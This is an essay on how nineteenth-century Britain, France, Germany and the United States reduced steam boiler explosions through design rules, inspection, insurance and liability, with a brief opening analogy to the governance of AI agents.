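# Boiler safety in the age of steam and what it suggests about AI agents

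## Why boilers exploded and how steam power spread

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire heats water to make steam under pressure. During the nineteenth century, mill owners, mining companies, shipowners, sawyers and farmers bought tens of thousands of boilers, and every year some of them exploded. Engineers, insurers and governments found ways to prevent explosions, but this took most of the century and happened much sooner in some countries than in others. That history bears on the wider question of whether safety practice can keep up when many independent owners each decide to adopt a dangerous technology.

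AI agents raise the question again. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal, with limited human direction at each step. Firms and private users are putting agents to work for their own purposes, much as mill owners once installed boilers. The rules, audits and insurance for agents are still being developed.

### How a boiler works and how it fails

The simplest stationary boiler (one fixed on land) was a cylinder of iron plates joined by rows of rivets, lying over a furnace and partly full of water. As the water boiled, steam collected above it and the pressure rose. A pipe carried the steam to an engine, where it drove a piston. A safety valve, usually held shut by a weight, opened and let steam out when the pressure passed a set limit.

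Whether the shell holds depends on the stress in the metal, the pull on each square inch of it:

stress = (pressure × diameter) ÷ (2 × wall thickness)

The formula follows from a balance of forces, as Roylance explains in *Pressure Vessels* (2001). In a one-inch-long ring of the boiler, the steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Only the metal at the two places where the halves meet, each as thick as the wall, holds them together. The stress along the length of the cylinder is half the stress around it, so a cylinder under too much pressure tends to split lengthwise, and the lengthwise seams matter most. In practice, plain cylindrical boilers generally did tear open first at a lengthwise seam over the fire, according to *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) by Marten, an engineer at an English boiler insurer.

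In a boiler 60 inches across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick, steam at 60 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure puts a stress of 60 × 60 ÷ 0.75, or 4,800 psi, on the plates. If the iron tears at 60,000 psi, the strength used in a worked example in the magazine Farm Collector, plate without seams would burst at a steam pressure of 750 psi. Riveted seams are weaker than the plates they join, and if they keep three-fifths of the strength, the bursting pressure falls to 450 psi. Engineers divided the bursting pressure by a "factor of safety" to set the allowed working pressure. With a factor of five, this boiler could work at 90 psi. If rust then ate away half the thickness of the plates, the limit would fall to 45 psi. A boiler still running at 60 psi would be over the limit, but its pressure gauge would not show that the plates had thinned.

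In 1866 Marten sorted 1,046 boiler explosions by cause. They had killed 4,076 people since the start of the century, on ships and locomotives as well as in factories.

| Cause | Explosions in Marten's list |
|---|---|
| Worn-out or corroded plates and rivets | 145 |
| Overpressure, from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 |
| Faulty construction, or neglect of timely repair | 125 |
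| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, scale on the plates, or bad placing over the fire | 114 |
| Outside causes such as lightning | 9 |
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |

Marten warned that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong, and the unclassified cases outnumber any single cause by more than two to one, but the mechanisms are clear enough. Corrosion thins the wall. When the water is low, the fire heats plates that have no water behind them to carry the heat away, so they soften and give way at ordinary pressure. Scale does similar harm by keeping the water off the iron. Tubes that carried the fire through the middle of the boiler saved fuel, but the steam pressed on them from outside, and long, wide ones without strengthening rings crumpled. Bad metal was a particular fault of early boilers. One that exploded in London in 1815, killing many people, was made of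 cast iron, and one side had been cast too thin.

Boiler attendants were largely responsible for blocked safety valves. Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that they put bricks on the valves to get more pressure. The factory inspector Robert Baker doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at, and knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Even so, Marten thought that sudden surges of pressure seldom caused explosions, and that more often the boiler had weakened over the years until it could not bear its usual pressure.

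### Why a burst boiler did so much damage

Many people thought boiler explosions did too much damage to be caused by steam alone. Some supposed that steam broke down into an explosive gas inside the boiler. A jury at Leicester accepted this explanation as late as 1866, in a case that Marten attributed to a manhole that had weakened the shell.

Most of the energy in a boiler is in the hot water. At 65 psi above atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 155°C instead of 100°C. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and the water is some 55 degrees too hot to stay liquid. Roughly a tenth of it flashes into steam, with each cubic foot of water giving off about 150 cubic feet of steam. That steam rips the rest of the boiler apart, even if the first tear was small.

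In a passage reprinted in *Steam*, an 1889 handbook from the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, the American engineer Robert Thurston estimated that a cubic foot of heated water at 60 to 70 psi has about as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. The boiler in the example above would hold about 260 cubic feet of water if it were 20 feet long and two-thirds full. Thurston also calculated that a plain cylinder boiler at 100 psi had enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air. Babcock & Wilcox had a reason to print such figures, because it sold "water-tube" boilers, which divide the water among many small tubes so that a break is likely to stay local.

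In a hydrostatic test, an inspector fills the boiler with cold water and raises the pressure above its working level. Cold water under pressure stores very little energy, so a weak shell leaks or cracks instead of blowing up. The test can find bad material and corrosion, but it cannot protect a boiler against the strain that occurs when one part of the shell is very hot and another is still cold, a danger Babcock & Wilcox thought engineers underrated.

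### From low pressure to high

Eighteenth-century boilers seldom exploded. Thomas Newcomen's pumping engine, introduced early in the century, filled a cylinder with steam and then condensed it, so that the atmosphere pushed the piston. Bartrip reports that boilers of the period rarely worked above 10 psi. Some early boilers had wooden tops, and a number collapsed inward when the pressure inside fell below atmospheric pressure.

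After 1800 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick and others began to use pressures above 30 psi. By the stress formula, this put at least three times the load on a boiler of the same size and thickness. James Watt, whose engines had dominated the trade until his main patent expired in 1800, had consistently opposed high-pressure steam. Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* acknowledges that commercial motives may have influenced him, but also that he was right about the danger.

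Buyers had good reasons to ignore the advice. An engine's power depends on the area of its piston times the pressure on it, so higher pressure allows a smaller engine. The American inventor Oliver Evans sold a 24-horsepower engine that weighed half a ton, a quarter as much as a Watt-type engine of equal power. His engines also cost about half as much to build. They burned somewhat more fuel, but that hardly mattered west of the Appalachians, where wood and coal were plentiful and money was short. Sawmills, flour mills and paper factories there adopted them quickly.

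Makers were selling these boilers before engineers firmly understood how they failed, and for decades designers learned mainly from accidents, as Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes. In Britain, Bartrip's figures show 2 recorded explosions in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s.

### A general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries can use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and it leads its users to invent new processes. Steam power meets all three criteria. It pumped water from mines, spun cotton, ground flour, and drove ships and trains. Each gain in pressure or fuel economy opened further uses.

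Historians still disagree about how widely steam power had spread by 1870. Earlier econometric studies concluded that British industry outside cotton and mining made little use of steam before then. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) attributes much of this conclusion to the studies' reliance on government Factory Returns, which covered only textiles until 1860. Bottomley instead searched makers' registers, newspapers and directories for every fixed engine in Suffolk, a farming county. The official return for 1850 lists three engines in the county, but Bottomley found 66. The 1870 return lists 1,792 horsepower in use, while Bottomley's revised total is about 5,200, from 305 engines. Flour mills had 96 of these engines and breweries had 22. Carpenters, printers, sewage works and land drainage schemes used others.

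Some of these jobs had no other practical source of power. The waterworks at Bury St Edmunds needed only about 8 horsepower, and the town's advisers ruled out the river because it did not fall far enough.

Scaling up from Suffolk, Bottomley estimates British steam capacity in 1870 at 3.3 million horsepower, 60 percent above the previous estimate, and puts manufacturing capacity at no less than double its earlier figure. The national total is less certain than the county one because it assumes that inspectors missed the same share of engines everywhere. Bottomley argues that they probably missed more outside Suffolk, because most English counties sent in incomplete returns. But they may well have missed less in Lancashire, where they had been visiting large textile mills since the 1830s. The finding that steam was widely used is firmer and matters more for safety, because it shows that boilers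 stood in small businesses across unrelated trades, which official returns often left out. Even Bottomley's list omits portable engines, which contractors hired out from farm to farm.

### Britain and France

Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, when Parliament first looked into regulating them. France had about 200 steam engines in the early 1820s. The estimates for later decades come mostly from Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, which compares the two countries.

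| Period | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1820s | thousands of boilers | about 200 engines |
| Late 1830s | over 3,000 engines in textiles alone | about 3,000 engines in all industry |
| 1860s | 80,000 engines, or 90,000 boilers | 25,000 engines |
| 1880s | 120,000 | 60,000 |

French industry started late, and coal cost more in France. The high price of coal pushed French manufacturers towards fuel-saving high-pressure engines sooner than their British rivals, many of whom stayed with Watt's low-pressure design. High-pressure steam appealed to Americans instead because the engine was cheap.

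The French figures are more reliable than the British ones. The French mining administration kept precise statistics, but Britain never counted its engines outside textiles, and the British figures are insurers' estimates. Engine and boiler counts can also differ, since a large mill might run one engine from several boilers.

### Counting explosions

The usual measure of boiler safety is the explosion rate, the number of explosions per year for every 10,000 boilers in use. A raw count of explosions cannot show whether boilers were getting safer, because the number of boilers was also rising. For steamboats, a rate per million person-miles works better, because exposure depends on how many people travel and how far.

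Explosion rates for the early period are uncertain because neither the number of explosions nor the number of boilers is known reliably. Britain recorded 483 explosions in the 1860s, or about 48 a year. With 90,000 boilers in use, that is a yearly rate of 5.4 per 10,000 boilers. But witnesses before a parliamentary committee in 1870 estimated that there were between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers, and the higher figure lowers the rate to 2.4.

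The count of explosions is also too low. Until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into a British factory explosion was the coroner's inquest, which was held only when someone had died. Marten found that most explosions of "haystack" boilers, a weak, round-topped type common at collieries, went unrecorded because the boilers stood apart from other buildings and seldom hurt enough people to attract notice. Babcock & Wilcox said the same of many American explosions in the 1880s. Records improved as the century went on, so some of the rise in the British figures comes from better counting, and the true rate in the early decades was higher than the recorded rate.

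### Four means of control

Countries tried four ways of reducing the rate of explosions, usually in combination. Design rules set a boiler's shape, material and thickness before it is used. A boiler code is a full written set of these rules that also covers construction and testing. In third-party inspection, someone other than the maker or owner examines the boiler. Insurers agree to pay for damage, so they have a motive to inspect a boiler first and charge more for a bad one. Liability law lets injured people recover their losses from whoever the courts hold responsible, most often the owner.

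Marten's list shows roughly which explosions each measure could help prevent. Design rules address faulty construction and weak tubes, which together caused 244 of the 649 explosions with a known cause. They do much less about the 145 caused by wear and corrosion, which begin after the sale and which a regular inspector is well placed to find. Another 251 came from wedged valves, low water and the faults he grouped with them, which depend mostly on what the attendant does from hour to hour. An inspector who visits a few times a year will rarely catch a brick on a valve, so for these the law has to work through the owner, who hires the attendant and decides how hard to run the boiler.

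## France and Germany: state rules and delegated inspection

France regulated steam boilers when it had few of them and before any had caused an accident there. The government could therefore set conditions for nearly every boiler France would ever use, without forcing owners to rebuild existing boilers or unfairly exempting those boilers. Fressoz gives this as one reason why France adopted a standard while Britain, where boilers were already common, rejected one in 1817.

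### From a ban to a locked valve

High-pressure boilers reached France in 1815, and buyers were wary of them, especially on boats. In 1822 a Paris society for the encouragement of industry praised a horse-driven paddle boat from Nantes.

That March, after the Paris newspapers had reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister, Corbière, banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling. In practice this shut them out of towns. The quarrel that followed is the subject of part of Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, which draws on the reports of the Paris health council. (Fressoz's later paper in English puts the ban in 1823, but the council was already attacking it in the summer of 1822.)

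The health council, which usually took the manufacturers' side, refused to apply the ban. A stoker could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by hanging more weight on the safety valve, so a consistent ban would have to cover every steam engine. High-pressure engines also got two or three times as much work out of the same coal, and so made less smoke. In July the council tried to let one owner install a boiler if he promised to keep it below two atmospheres. The prefect of police rejected this because nobody could watch the stoker all day, and he wanted safety to come from the construction of the apparatus.

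Corbière withdrew the ban and asked the Academy of Sciences for advice. In April 1823 its committee, which included the mathematician Laplace and the physicist Ampère, proposed two devices to limit the pressure without relying on the stoker. One was an extra safety valve that the stoker could not reach. The other was the fusible plate, a disc of lead, tin and bismuth that melted at a chosen temperature. Water boiling in a closed vessel has one temperature for each pressure, so a disc that melts at a set temperature opens a hole at a set pressure. To choose the right alloys, engineers needed to know the exact temperature for each pressure. The government asked the Academy to determine these temperatures for pressures up to 24 atmospheres, and its physicists measured the pressures with a 20-metre glass tube against the tower of a Paris school.

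On 29 October 1823, Louis XVIII signed the *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*. Anyone who wanted to run a boiler above two atmospheres had to get a permit, declare the working pressure and keep to it. Before a boiler went on sale, a state engineer gave it a hydrostatic test at five times that pressure and marked the working pressure on it. Every boiler needed two valves, each large enough to release the excess steam by itself. The stoker could use one, while the other was locked under a grille and the owner kept the key. The boiler also needed two fusible plates, one that melted at 10°C above its normal temperature and a wider one, under the grille, that melted at 20°C above. On a boiler working at 5 atmospheres, or about 152°C, the plates would melt at roughly 6½ and 8 atmospheres.

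Some clauses were meant to limit the damage if a boiler burst anyway. The boiler room had to have at least 27 times the volume of the boiler and large windows on two sides, with light frames that opened outwards. A wall at least a metre thick had to separate it from neighbouring houses and from the owner's own workshops, and nobody could live or work above it.

France already had a state corps of mining engineers, and the government had them enforce the boiler rules. An engineer in each of the 90 or so départements had to visit every high-pressure boiler there at least once a year.

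The rules protected owners as well as neighbours. With a permit and a stamped boiler, a manufacturer could run a high-pressure engine in the middle of a town, and the neighbours lost their best ground for complaint. Fressoz finds the same arrangement in the rules for gasworks that the government issued a year later. Officials struck out the precautions that would have needed constant watching and kept the ones an inspector could confirm in a single visit. The lock, stamp and metal disc required on boilers also suited an administration with few inspectors.

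### The thickness formula of 1828

The French rules did not at first say how thick a boiler's plates should be. In 1828 the mining administration issued a formula:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum permitted thickness in millimetres, d is the inside diameter in centimetres, and n is the working pressure in atmospheres, measured from a vacuum. Subtracting one from n gives the excess over the outside air pressure, which strains the shell. Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal shape of a technical object.

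For a boiler 80 centimetres across at a pressure of 5 atmospheres, the first part is 0.018 × 80 × 4 = 5.76. With the 3 added, the plates must be 8.76 millimetres thick, about a third of an inch.

The first part is the stress formula solved for thickness, with the stress limited to about 4,100 psi. The extra 3 millimetres, which did not depend on the pressure, stiffened the shell and made up for the strength that iron lost through bending, heat and wear.

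The formula set low pressure limits for wide boilers. It would have held the 60-inch boiler in the earlier example to 35 psi, whereas a factor of safety of five would have allowed 90 psi. To run at 60 psi, that boiler would have needed plates 14.2 millimetres thick, one and a half times as thick as its own. But the administration limited plates to 14 millimetres because the fire did too much damage to thicker ones. A maker who reached this limit had to accept a lower pressure or build a narrower boiler, and at 8 atmospheres no boiler could be wider than 87 centimetres.

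Fressoz gives the French factor of safety as ten, because the plates had to withstand twice the test pressure and the test was at five times the working pressure. This figure needs a small correction, because in May 1828 the government cut the test to three times the working pressure for boilers of rolled copper or wrought iron, and kept the fivefold test only for cast iron. A harsh test could stretch the metal permanently and leave the boiler weaker. Makers were to choose plates that could bear three times the new test pressure, which gives a factor of nine, not counting the extra 3 millimetres. Either factor is about double the five that English engineers recommended in the 1850s.

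The margin was so large for two reasons. Iron plate varied greatly in quality, and the administration would not rely on the trade's own grades, so it had to assume poor metal. It also expected boilers to wear, and the mining engineers wanted makers to sell only boilers that could still pass the test pressure after long use. French boilermakers were indignant at the waste of metal, and English engineers doubted the value of the margin because they thought tough, ductile iron did more for safety than thick iron.

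### Objections to the French rules

The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, a society of manufacturers in Alsace, refused to apply the rules to the letter because it thought the locked valve dangerous. A valve that nobody moves can stick to its seat, and nobody could check a locked one. The government partly acknowledged this problem in its instructions. It advised stokers to lift the lever of the open valve from time to time to make sure it had not stuck, and urged owners to visit the locked one every day. The locked valve's reliability therefore depended on the owner, and in the same instructions the government warned owners against ordering their stokers to overload the valves.

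Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for Haut-Rhin, the département around Mulhouse, reported that only 4 of its 20 boilers had fusible plates.

A manual from the École Centrale, an engineering school in Paris, complained in 1830 that most accidents came from poor maintenance, yet owners who had met the standard had legal protection when their boilers blew up. Owners who had not met it faced little more legal risk, because breaches were so common in the first half of the century that judges did not consider one enough for a conviction.

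After an explosion the local mining engineer reported on the cause. Of 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848, the engineers left only four unexplained and blamed about a third on workers' mistakes. English boiler insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for one in ten. Fressoz attributes the gap to the engineers' self-interest, because a worn-out boiler reflected badly on the engineer who was supposed to have inspected it, while a drunk or sleeping stoker did not. This is plausible, and the central commission in Paris sometimes rejected reports that were too hard on the worker. But the insurers also had a motive to blame owners, their customers, who would buy more cover if they feared the courts. Marten's British list attributed about a fifth of the explained explosions to overpressure and carelessness. Some of the low-water cases were probably the attendant's fault too, which would put the workers'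 share closer to the French third than to the insurers' tenth.

The yearly visit was the weakest part of the system. The visitor looked only at the outside of each boiler and checked for the valve, the fusible plate and the water gauge, although the mining engineer was supposed to record the boiler's condition and have it withdrawn if it was dangerous. This check could not detect corrosion on the inside of the plates. Thick plates take longer to corrode to a dangerous point, but somebody still has to notice when they do.

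### What the standard achieved

Despite these faults, the rules set a minimum standard. Fressoz concludes that the average French boiler was safer than the British boilers that insurers did not inspect, but more dangerous than the ones they did. British boilers varied far more in safety because no rule applied to the worst of them.

French industrialists later blamed the thickness rule for slowing the spread of steam. French boilers did cost more, and at an 1860 inquiry their makers worried that British rivals could sell for 30 to 40 percent less. But the makers, who had every reason to complain about the rule, attributed the difference to the price of coal, iron and copper and to the larger, better-equipped British workshops.

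The rule may even have encouraged a safer design. Because the legal thickness rose with the diameter, makers could save metal by avoiding wide shells. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a water-tube boiler and advertised it as explosion-proof. In the 1890s the Royal Navy fitted Belleville boilers to its cruisers. Fressoz is right to say only that the French emphasis on thickness "seems to have played an important role". Babcock & Wilcox built up its water-tube business in the United States, where no law fixed the thickness of a factory boiler, so the standard was at most one cause among several. At least the rule did not prevent makers from finding a better design.

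### The retreat of 1865 and the owners' associations

Enforcement depended on a corps of engineers who worked mainly on mines. Each of France's 90 départements had two or three steam engines on average in the early 1820s and nearly 280 by the 1860s. The government let industrialists do more and more of the checking themselves, until the standard was hardly applied.

In January 1865 a decree abolished the thickness rule. Makers still had to fit a second safety valve and a water-level indicator, which British makers generally fitted anyway. The decree also ended the mining engineers' yearly visits. Industrialists had pressed for the change with the fair technical argument that makers had no reason to buy better metal if the law required it to be just as thick. The government hoped that makers with more freedom would also take more responsibility.

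In the same year the manufacturers of the Mulhouse society, who had resisted the state's locked valve, founded an owners' association, through which boiler owners employed their own inspectors. They modelled it on the Manchester Steam Users' Association in England.

A decree of 1880 brought back the yearly inspection in a stricter form. Every boiler had to be examined inside and out, which the mining engineers had never done. But the government did not specify who should carry out the examinations.

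Boiler owners founded 11 associations between 1870 and 1900. At the start of the twentieth century, these inspected about 30 percent of France's 100,000 boilers. The owners of the other roughly 70,000 had the same duty, but the decree did not require them to use an outside inspector.

### Prussia, Baden and the Mannheim explosion

Germany was a collection of separate states until 1871, and their boiler rules differed. Prussia regulated boilers early, with a royal cabinet order on their installation in 1831, according to *Die Entwicklung der Dampfkesselinspektion und der Aufsicht über die »überwachungspflichtigen Anlagen«*, a chapter in a history of German labour inspection. From then on owners needed official approval for a boiler, and from 1856 officials also inspected boilers regularly. The Grand Duchy of Baden, in the south-west, was more liberal and had no inspections.

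On 28 January 1865 a boiler exploded in a brewery in Mannheim, Baden's largest industrial centre, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history, the boiler had a cracked shell and had lost water, a defect that an inspector could have found in time. The Baden government and the boiler owners wanted an inspection body, and 22 businessmen met in Mannheim on 6 January 1866 and founded a "society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers".

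TÜV SÜD, the inspection company that grew out of this society, says the founders preferred to organise supervision themselves, through independent and neutral experts, rather than wait for the state. It also calls the society the first of its kind on the European mainland, although by Fressoz's dates the one at Mulhouse was slightly older.

Few other owners wanted to join at first. Membership grew only in 1868, when Baden's trade ministry issued a decree calling on all boiler owners to join. The society could then afford an engineer and hired Carl Isambert, a 29-year-old who had worked at an iron and steel company. On a first tour of Baden that autumn, he found badly designed boilers, wedged safety valves, and owners and attendants who did not know how to run their boilers safely. He reported defects and also gave advice, and on his second tour he found much less to complain about.

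Similar associations followed in Hamburg, Magdeburg, Munich and Hanover. Within ten years Germany had about twenty.

### How a private association came to inspect for the state

German lawyers use the word *Beleihung* for an arrangement in which a private body exercises a defined public power that still belongs to the state. Boiler inspection in Germany worked roughly this way.

1. The state put a legal duty on the owner. A Baden law of January 1874, for example, obliged owners to admit experts for an official inspection, provide the labour and equipment it needed, and pay for it.
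2. Unless the owner made other arrangements, a state inspector carried out the inspection.
3. Owners who preferred their own inspectors formed an association, paid into a common fund and hired engineers with the money.
4. The state accepted the association's inspections in place of its own. From 1871, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, members did not have to admit a state inspector. Businessmen in Elberfeld and Barmen, two neighbouring Prussian towns, founded an association in 1872, and the authorities soon gave it the power to carry out official safety inspections, as the German museum catalogue museum-digital records.
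5. An association engineer's visit now satisfied the law. An owner who stayed out of the association, or left it, still had the state inspector to deal with.

The owner paid in either case. Joining an association changed who employed the inspector and perhaps made the visit more useful, since an engineer like Isambert could also show the owner how to run the boiler efficiently.

Around 1900 the German states began to hand all inspection over to the associations. This saved the states money and kept officials out of the factories. The legal historian Ina vom Feld's study of Prussian boiler law from 1831 to 1914 has the word *Staatsentlastung* ("relief of the state") in its title.

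By 1900 the German Empire had 28 associations, whose 273 engineers supervised 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV Nord's *From DÜV to TÜV*. That is about 326 boilers per engineer, or roughly one for every working day of the year. The German associations looked after about three times as many boilers as the French ones, most likely because membership in Germany replaced a visit from the state inspector. France had stopped its own yearly visits in 1865, so a French owner who joined an association took on an extra inspection. After 1880 French owners did need a yearly inspection, but they could get one without joining an association. The Mannheim society's early history fits this explanation, since it also had few members until the government pressed owners to join.

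The associations later began inspecting lifts, pressure vessels, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. When Baden ordered car inspections in 1906, the Mannheim society sent twelve of its boiler engineers to the carmaker Benz for training. Between 1936 and 1938 the boiler associations took the name Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association), or TÜV, which German motorists still know from the sticker on their number plates.

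### Inspectors on the owners' payroll

Association engineers inspected the boilers of the members who paid their salaries. They might pass a bad boiler to keep a member happy, but several features of the German arrangement discouraged this.

The inspector's salary came from a common fund, not from the owner whose boiler was being inspected. An offended member could threaten to leave, but the threat was weak because leaving meant going back to the state inspector. It would have been much stronger if owners could have switched to a more lenient inspector, as the French decree of 1880 allowed.

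The other members also had reasons to want honest inspections. They had formed the association partly to keep the state out of their factories, and a run of explosions under the association's supervision would have given officials a reason to return. The Mannheim society's original articles provided for insurance as well as inspection, so an explosion at one factory could cost the whole society money. Under Baden's 1874 act, an owner or manager who neglected the duties it imposed still faced a fine of up to 600 marks or up to three months in prison.

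At first the engineers decided for themselves what counted as a sound boiler, which left plenty of room for leniency. The associations did not agree on binding principles for testing materials until 1881, and guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler shells followed in 1884. Outsiders could then compare an engineer's verdict with a published rule.

It is hard to say how well these checks worked, because much of the evidence comes from the associations and their successors. A year after the first inspections, Isambert told the society's general meeting that none of the boilers under inspection posed an acute risk of explosion, but he was an employee reporting to the boilers' owners. Explosions continued, including one at Eschweiler, near Aachen, in 1881. The national figures are more independent. Between 1882 and 1892, Germany had 2.2 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, and France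 had 4.8. But the German figure covers boilers inspected by state officials as well as those inspected by the associations, so it reflects the whole German system, including the state inspections that owners joined an association to avoid.

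## American steamboats: three federal laws, 1838 to 1871

Federal safety regulation in the United States began with steamboat boilers, but the states acted first. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and Louisiana, Indiana, Kentucky, Illinois and Wisconsin followed within a decade. These laws achieved little, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, because a state could apply them only to travel within its own borders. Congress could regulate commerce between the states, and on that ground the Supreme Court had broken up New York's steamboat monopoly in *Gibbons v. Ogden* in 1824.

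In the three decades after 1816, 185 steamboats blew up on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers, compared with 45 in the rest of the country. Boatbuilders there, like the western mills, chose cheap high-pressure engines. A typical boat carried a row of up to seven wrought-iron boilers, each about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that these boilers mostly exploded at or near a landing. Crews kept the fires burning while passengers and freight came aboard, to avoid the delay of raising steam again. But the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat stopped. The water level then dropped, and the fire heated metal that water no longer covered. A separate pump, which boatmen called the "doctor",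 solved this problem, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to look into the causes. Ingham sent out two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them. He read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying the question. The Institute could afford only to send questionnaires, so Ingham offered it money for experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500. Historians consider Ingham's funding the first federal grant for scientific research.

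Between 1831 and 1836, Bache's group tested the popular theories of boiler explosions one by one. It used a three-foot-long iron boiler in a brick furnace and a small glass boiler with brass ends, which let the experimenters compare the gauge readings with the true water level.

- Some people believed that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and that the hydrogen exploded. The experimenters showed that it did not break down. (The Leicester jury that accepted a gas explosion in 1866 was thirty years behind.)
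- A respected engineer held that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The experimenters found the reverse: the more water they injected, the further the pressure fell.
- Western boatmen thought that only a sudden rise in pressure could cause an explosion. In an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia, the group raised the pressure in a boiler slowly until it blew up.

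The group also examined the fusible metals that French law required. It found that steam pressure could squeeze some ingredients out of the alloy, making it less reliable. Bache proposed sealing the alloy in a metal tube to protect it from the pressure while still exposing it to the heat. A second committee, under Walter Johnson, measured how iron and copper lost strength at high temperatures.

The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837, recommending inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties. Only 500 copies of the report on explosions were printed, and it otherwise appeared only in instalments in the Institute's own journal, so few people on the rivers saw it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted it at length. Practical knowledge that the government had paid for therefore took about thirteen years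 to reach a wide readership.

### The Moselle and the Act of 1838

On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, reputedly the fastest boat on the western rivers, stopped just above Cincinnati to pick up a group of immigrants. As it pulled away, all four of its boilers exploded. Nobody knew exactly how many people were aboard, and estimates of the dead vary. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) gives 81, a figure from an 1856 steamboat directory, while Langlois and colleagues give 151.

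The Senate had passed a steamboat bill that January, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* explosion. In July, Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers. Owners now needed a licence, and to keep it they had to have the hull inspected every year and the boilers every six months. The local federal judge appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in making engines or boilers.

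The inspector had to state whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but Congress did not define the phrase. It set no pressure limit or minimum thickness and required no hydrostatic test. Langlois and colleagues argue that without a hydrostatic test, even a careful look at a boiler was nearly useless. The boiler's owner paid the inspector $5 directly for each inspection, which was the inspector's only income from the work. The later German association engineers did not take their fees directly from the owners whose boilers they inspected. Many of the American inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent.

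Judges also had trouble finding good inspectors. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that people who understood steamboats tended to have a financial interest in the boats, which disqualified them as inspectors. Each inspector decided what counted as safe, so the standard varied from port to port.

The Act required a boat's crew to open the safety valve at landings to keep the steam down, or pay a $200 fine. Opening the valve relieved the pressure but added no water to the boiler, and the escaping steam took some out. A failed bill of 1832 had come closer to the real problem, low water, since it would have banned raising steam at a stop without an adequate water supply.

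The 1838 Act required owners to hire "experienced and skilful engineers" and made an explosion evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. It did not define a skilful engineer, and some engineers had served apprenticeships of only three months. A bill of January 1844 would have set qualifications for engineers, and another proposal would have required two disinterested witnesses at every inspection. According to a document printed for Congress in 1840, the Act had done some good but "falls far short" of protecting the public. The document listed 41 steamboat accidents on the western waters in 1839.

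### The Act of 1852

According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on the 1852 Act, boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before it. That is hard to reconcile with the figures of Langlois and colleagues, which imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Public anger also followed the wreck of the *Henry Clay*, which killed at least 70 people. The boat was racing a rival down the Hudson in July with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats.

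The Steamboat Act of 30 August 1852 set measurable standards for boiler inspections. Inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test every year at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act's standard was a new boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates of good iron. It was allowed a working pressure of 110 psi, so its test pressure was 165 psi. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one.

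By the stress formula, 110 psi in such a boiler puts a stress of 9,240 psi on the plates. If the iron tears at 60,000 psi and the riveted seams keep three-fifths of that strength, the factor of safety is a little under four. The French thickness rule then in force would have limited the same boiler to about 26 psi. Congress accepted a much thinner margin than the French and relied on the yearly test to find boilers that no longer had that margin.

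The Act also required boats to have a water supply that worked whether or not they were moving, which was the point the 1838 Act had missed. Makers had to stamp boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Inspectors could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach, and anyone who deliberately overloaded a valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which lasted one year. Inspectors examined each engineer's knowledge, experience and habits, and could revoke the licence for negligence.

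Congress also changed how inspectors were paid. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors at $1,500 a year. Under them, the main ports each had an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers, on salaries from $200 to $2,000. Owners still paid a yearly fee of $20 to $35, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government now paid for inspections instead of the owners. The fee went to the Treasury, and an inspector who took any payment beyond his salary lost the job. If one board refused a boat a certificate, no other board could inspect it until the owner had fixed the faults.

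Western owners had wanted an inspection service of this kind, and they also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners may have favored licensing because it moved some of the cost of training and selecting engineers onto the government and the engineers themselves, and because it stopped rivals from undercutting careful owners by hiring unqualified men.

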